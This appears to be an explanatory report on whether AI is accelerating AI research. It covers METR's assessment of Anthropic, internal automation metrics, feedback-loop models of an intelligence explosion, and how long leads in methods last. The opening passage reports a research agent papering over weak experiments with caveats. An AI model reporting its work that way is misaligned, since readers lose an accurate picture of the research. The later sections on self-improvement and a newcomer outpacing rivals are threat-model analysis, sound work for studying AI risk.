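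A shortage of money doesn't explain this, because both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent. The agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agent usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment, so better checking alone would not have been enough.

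Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

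## What developers' own records show

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent working alone, whereas agents at the leading AI companies work alongside researchers, with far more compute and on methods that outsiders haven't seen. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest outside look so far at how much these agents speed up research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

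METR staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, they received benchmark scores for unreleased models, past data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute, headcounts, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for this kind of work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

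METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Team members disagreed, but most who worked on the project accepted the doubling.

The main measurement behind this uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Pace here means index points gained per year. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 10 points a year and then began to gain 19. By an Epoch AI rule of thumb that Naam cites, every five points roughly double the length of task a model can complete. The yearly growth in task length would then have risen from fourfold to about 14-fold.

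Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, said the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. With only the public models, according to thezvi, one could still argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old pace. The newer models make that argument much harder to defend, but they cover only a few months, a short time for distinguishing a lasting change of trend from a couple of good models in a row.

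The result also depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or its earlier pace may have been unusually slow. For a newcomer competing with the whole field, 1.4 is arguably more relevant.

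METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. The acceleration may be smaller than it looks because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally low. It may be larger because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

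### How much of it AI caused

Faster growth in compute was an obvious possible explanation for the better models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. That revenue could have paid for enough extra chips to account for the improvement.

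METR had Anthropic's training compute figures for the main areas of development, so it could check whether compute had started growing faster when the scores did. It says it is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration in scores.

This finding is narrow because Anthropic kept adding compute, so we can't tell from its record how fast better software would have improved the models on a fixed stock of chips. METR's statement also doesn't cover the chips that run AI agents. If a company doubles its pace by running many more agents, AI did cause the speedup, but the company also needed a lot of extra computing.

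METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then at 1.9 times the old pace, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

METR found the staff interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace. Employees said the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers and less from fully autonomous work, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

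It also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Epoch AI studied an earlier acceleration in which, within a few months, developers started using more compute to run models, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and trained models to reason before answering. A company that makes several such changes at once can't easily work out how much each contributed, even with all its own data.

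Employees reported much larger gains than METR's conclusion suggests. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

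METR has good reason to be cautious about self-reports. In its early-2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI tools were making them faster, but METR found that their tasks took 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a lot since then, so that figure is a poor guide to their effect in 2026, but people's ability to judge their own speed has probably changed less.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A researcher with less access might well have kept one of the earlier views.

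Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report to avoid helping rivals go faster. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together.

### The estimates before METR's

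Anthropic had already published estimates of its own acceleration in system cards, the technical reports it releases with its models. The table lists them next to METR's.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
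| METR, other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3–3) |

The rise across the first three rows, over about six weeks, isn't good evidence that research sped up that much. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. The interval around 1.9 also contains both earlier figures.

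The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

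METR's other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have also been critical. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. The staff survey the report cited was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

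McCandlish promised in a statement on 5 November, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic would publish its own, fuller analysis of the pace of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

### What Anthropic measures in its own work

Anthropic's internal figures cover several stages of research, and AI's contribution looks largest at the stages that are easiest to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure measures how much of the code Claude typed, but not how much of the thinking behind it Claude did or how much of the code Anthropic would have written without Claude.

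The rise in code per person is somewhat more informative, because it limits how slow the rest of the job can be. Suppose coding once took half a researcher's time, and each piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only double their research, and so their useful code, whereas Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code.

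Kwa used this kind of reasoning to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, though he stressed that others at METR disagreed with him. Every standard economic model he tried gave that result, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. That is a large assumption, because if code now takes almost no effort to write, people will write code they would once have considered a waste of time. In a comment on Kwa's note, one reader described testing more product ideas at lower cost while finding good ones about as often as before.

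Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic's test is strong evidence that the models improved at optimizing code, but a poor guide to what they can add to frontier research. If a person can quadruple a program's speed in a working day, the program had many easy gains left. Late in the NanoGPT speedrun, people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a difference this large fits the argument that earlier searchers take the easy gains. Each model in the test also starts with the same original code, so it repeats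 its predecessor's gains instead of building on them.

Claude has also done some less mechanical work. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

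Anthropic also tested judgment. It took 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. The rise between models is more meaningful, though it still relies on one Claude model's assessment of another.

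In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in these data but completed none of it entirely on its own. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. To extrapolate this way, he would have to assume that the work Claude can't yet lead is no harder to hand over than the work it already leads.

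### OpenAI's measurements and Naam's objection

In a September 2026 post called "Research acceleration", OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days' length under human direction. In OpenAI's own measurements, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July alone than over the whole period.

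These findings are compatible because the intern can ask for help. A system that needs occasional correction may still save a researcher days of work, even though it can't run the research unattended.

Naam bases much of his case against an intelligence explosion on this gap. Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR coding tasks about three hours long. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb, he estimates that the same success rate corresponds to tasks of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 15 minutes is about 6% of the first estimate and 2% of the second. He acknowledges that the tasks differ and that some gap is to be expected, but thinks one this large should make people wary of judging research ability from benchmarks.

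He concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 is enough, the current loop is at about 0.1 to 0.2. This works like Yudkowsky's k. When people and new chips produce one unit of progress, AI adds another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which lead to a further 0.01 to 0.04, and so on. With loop strength k, the total is:

total progress = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

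The total is 1.11 if k is 0.1 and 1.25 if k is 0.2, so AI would raise the pace by 11% to 25%, and the pace would then level off. The loop could be this weak if returns to extra agents fall sharply, which is the other main part of Naam's case. For example, a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.5 give an r of 0.2 in the growth equation.

METR's results, which came later, allow a rough check. If we again assume that AI caused 80% of the extra speed and that the feedback has had time to take full effect, the formula gives the loop strength that would produce each estimate of the pace.

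| Pace compared with before | Pace from AI's part alone | Loop strength k | Further strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 0.24 | 4.1 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

At METR's central estimate, the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but it falls short by much less than Naam calculated. Its strength is closer to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. At the low end of METR's range, Naam's figure is still possible.

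The value of k implied by the table could be too high or too low. It could be too high if companies handed a lot of work to AI quickly, which may have given them a burst of speed that a weak loop can't maintain. It could be too low if the latest models haven't yet had time to affect their successors. k may also be rising with each generation, in which case no single value would describe it for long. Naam's evidence on research tasks came from OpenAI, while METR studied only Anthropic.

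Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called himself agnostic and said the case rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become superhuman at most things with or without an intelligence explosion. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

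### Why a doubled pace doesn't reveal r

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. To overcome both, Anthropic would have needed a remarkable increase in some other input, and AI labor is the natural candidate. But if effort increased enough, the pace could double even though each unit of effort achieved far less than before.

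The growth equation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company's efficiency triples over a year while its pace of progress doubles, and set λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, at 0.6. The value of r then depends on how much research effort grew over the same year:

| Growth in research effort | Progress per unit of effort, compared with before | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 50% | 4.8 |
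| 8-fold | 25% | 1.2 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 0.8 |
| 20-fold | 10% | 0.6 |

In every row, the pace doubles but each unit of effort produces less progress than it did before. An increase in effort of about 9.5-fold corresponds to an r of 1. Only if the increase were smaller than that would r be high enough for fully automated research to accelerate.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row is closest. Kwa's estimate allows for researchers producing a little over twice as much as before, while the October polls suggest 12 times as much. Hiring and extra compute for experiments would add to either figure. The uncertainty about effort is large enough to be consistent with anything from a strong explosion to a fairly quick slowdown.

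The extrapolation in Cotra's subtitle depends on the same question: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The doubling alone doesn't show that acceleration compounds.

METR received several of the figures that a better estimate would need, including the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and spending on AI agents. It would still have to decide how many researchers a given amount of agent spending is worth. METR's remark that it observed no strong diminishing returns is more directly relevant to r than the doubling is. If that holds up, it counts against the bottom rows of the table. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so for now readers have to take METR's judgment on trust.

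## How long a lead in methods lasts

If Anthropic's research has doubled in pace and its rivals' hasn't, Anthropic's lead will grow until they can do the same. If they learn how within a few months, the whole field speeds up and Anthropic stays about as many months ahead as before. Rivals don't need the same methods if they can reach the same results another way.

### How methods reach rivals

Methods spread fastest through publication, which makes them available to every competitor at once. A developer can also release a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it and study its design, but the release usually leaves out the training data and the full training recipe. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's servers.

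People take methods with them when they change jobs, and researchers at different companies talk to each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this helps leading companies as well as followers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others have moved from universities to the companies with the most chips. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

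A rival can also train its model on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, were enough to train smaller models. The largest scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On a harder test, the smallest scored 29% and R1 scored 80%.

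A developer that trains on the outputs of a stronger model gets a better model of its own, but it doesn't get the method used to train the stronger model and learns little about how to train the next one.

Finally, a rival may rediscover a method once it knows that someone else has succeeded. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others that the effort is worthwhile. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, using limited public information.

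A rival that learned a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 but published little about how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of its estimate for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute. The new method also accounts for only part of the difference. DeepSeek had released R1's base model, V3, in December 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. About four-fifths of R1's compute went into this base model, which DeepSeek would have wanted anyway.

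A listing on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The listed article covers pricing as well as training, and a price also depends on the company's profit margin.

R1 matched o1 on some tests but not all. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds it did not fully catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

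GPT-4 was much harder to match than o1. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match it on the same machine-learning tasks, with Meta's Llama 3 405B. One likely reason is that matching GPT-4 required a very large training run, while matching o1 mostly required DeepSeek to train a model it already had in a new way. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a lead in methods may disappear sooner than a lead in compute.

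### The measured lag

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the older model's, the average lag would be six months.

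Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind.

The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This also suggests that four months is towards the low end of reasonable estimates.

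Public benchmarks may make the lag of open models look shorter still, because developers seem to tune these models more heavily for those tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models poorly in private tests.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

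AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But AI research consists largely of long projects, so a larger gap on long tasks would matter for self-improvement. AISI previously measured a lag of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. It judged the strongest closed US models to be significantly more capable.

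Newer estimates of the lag are slightly longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 and Epoch's own cyber index to estimate a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general index, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
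| Open and closed models, AISI's cyber tests, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese and US models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found a shrinking gap in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI found a slightly growing one on its general index, but they used different tests and models.

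The lead among top developers changes hands quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the general index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

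A company can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models does. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by about one point in March 2026. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed GPT-5.4 Pro, so the company kept its lead. However, the range of uncertainty around each score was about ten points wide, far more than the margins between the models.

### Why following can be cheaper

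The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, measured catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the team listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how quickly the required compute had fallen.

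By the median estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold per year. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold. Both are far above Ho and colleagues' estimate of about threefold, which left out the training that developers do after the main run.

MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold. The uncertainty is large because some of the fitted lines use very few models. The line for one score used two models released five weeks apart and gave a twofold fall per year, while the line for the next score down gave a fall of almost 30,000-fold.

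A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew that objection. Other remaining objections are that newer models may do well partly because developers tuned them for the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer each question. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

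Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's training compute and its compute stays the same. These rates imply very different waits before it can reach the leader's current level:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Followers can save money by training on data that a stronger model has written, by knowing which goals are reachable, and by skipping some of the leader's failed experiments. The last saving could be large, since AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. But according to Epoch AI, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they are copying only part of what they need.

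### What rivals may not be able to copy

Compute is the most obvious advantage that a rival can't copy. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks that training on a leader's outputs can make up for a several-fold difference in compute but probably not a tenfold one. Other ways of catching up help much less, because the leader can use them too. The company with more chips also benefits more from methods whose gains grow with scale.

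The leader can also block some of the routes rivals use to catch up. If it keeps its best model private, rivals can't train on that model's outputs, and outsiders will underestimate the lead. For example, if a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, while its open-weight rivals release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months is really seven.

Anthropic is also withholding methods. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, co-founder McCandlish said information about what caused the speedup was redacted from METR's report because it is commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about.

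This is some evidence that Anthropic thinks its rivals don't yet know everything behind the speedup and could use what they're missing. But many employees presumably know how it works, and some may move to other companies. Anthropic also told rivals that such a speedup was possible when it let METR publish the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Similarly, OpenAI showed rivals that reasoning models were possible when it released o1.

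### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a lead in compute will eventually stop mattering. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. They measure the gap in loss, or how badly each model predicts text:

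gap = A · (gₕ · gₐ)^(−αt) · C₀^(−α) − A · (gₕ · gₐ · gᵢ)^(−αt) · C₀^(−α)

Here C₀ is the starting compute, t is the number of years, and A and α are constants from earlier experiments. The yearly growth factors are 1.4 for chips (gₕ), 2.8 for algorithms (gₐ) and 3.57 for the larger developer's spending (gᵢ).

With their figures, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years, the larger developer spends $336 million on a training run, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. Each model's loss is approaching a floor, and the larger developer's gets close sooner, so extra compute reduces the loss by less and less.

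Gundlach and colleagues assume that methods spread instantly, so all developers benefit equally from better algorithms, but they don't test this. The assumption is crucial when the lead is in methods. If the leader's private methods improved faster every year, they would act like extra compute in the formula, and the gap in loss would still eventually shrink. The result therefore depends mainly on whether loss is the right thing to measure.

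Their data gave the argument mixed support. The best models that were cheap to run had moved much closer to the frontier, but among small models, which they used as a rough stand-in for small training budgets, the gap to the frontier was constant or growing. They were also unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these can go beyond imitating human text.

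A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, and under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C), where C is training compute. If performance rises in proportion to log C, the gap grows by the same amount every year.

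Two models can differ little in accuracy per step but greatly in how many projects they finish. Suppose the leader's model completes 99.9% of research steps correctly and the follower's completes 99%, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. If a project has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, the leader finishes 37% of its projects and the follower about 0.004%. A self-improving system that works through long chains of experiments might be closer to this example than to a short exam.

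Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that indexes like Epoch AI's rise roughly in proportion to log C, so a gap on such an index need not close. The average gap between open and closed models was about 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and 8 points in the first five months of 2026. This isn't a clean test of either paper, because open-model developers don't have fixed budgets.

### A four-month lead at two speeds

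Suppose two laboratories each triple their efficiency every year, and one is four months ahead. The leader is 1.44 times as efficient as the follower, and that ratio stays the same as long as both keep the same pace.

Now suppose the leader starts to progress twice as fast while the follower continues as before and copies nothing.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's efficiency advantage | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
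|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 times | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 4 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 4.3 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 24 | 13 times | 14 months | 28 months |

Epoch AI and AISI measure lags like those in the third column. In this example, that lag doesn't change for the first four months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. By then the leader's efficiency advantage has grown from 1.4 times to 2.1 times. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that nobody has recently started to pull away.

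The outcome changes if the follower can copy everything from the leader four months later, including whatever made the leader faster. The follower then also doubles its pace in month four, and the leader's advantage stays at 2.1 times. The lead is still four months, but each of those months now brings twice as much progress.

The table also assumes that the leader speeds up only once. Interconnects predicts something like this, because better research infrastructure raises the rate of experimentation by a fixed amount. If each improvement made the leader still faster, the gap would grow more quickly than in the table.

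### What this means for a newcomer

A self-improving newcomer would start behind the leaders, so whatever shortens their leads would help it at first. Rapid progress while catching up would be weak evidence that it could pass them.

Over several years of catching up quickly, Chinese developers have come within four months of the best US models, but none has taken the lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so a newcomer with plenty of chips might do better.

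If a newcomer did get ahead, its methods might spread less easily than those of past leaders. People did most of the research behind those earlier leads, and they spread what they learned by talking, publishing and changing jobs. A private AI system's findings spread only if its owner allows it. The newcomer's lead might also come from hundreds of small changes, which are harder to remember or guess than one big idea. But if the newcomer used a model that rivals could also rent, they could run a similar search and might find many of the same improvements.

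Copying would also have to keep up with research. Hiring people, repeating experiments and training a new model take months. If efficiency doubled every month, a rival that copied everything four months late would have only about 6% of the leader's efficiency.
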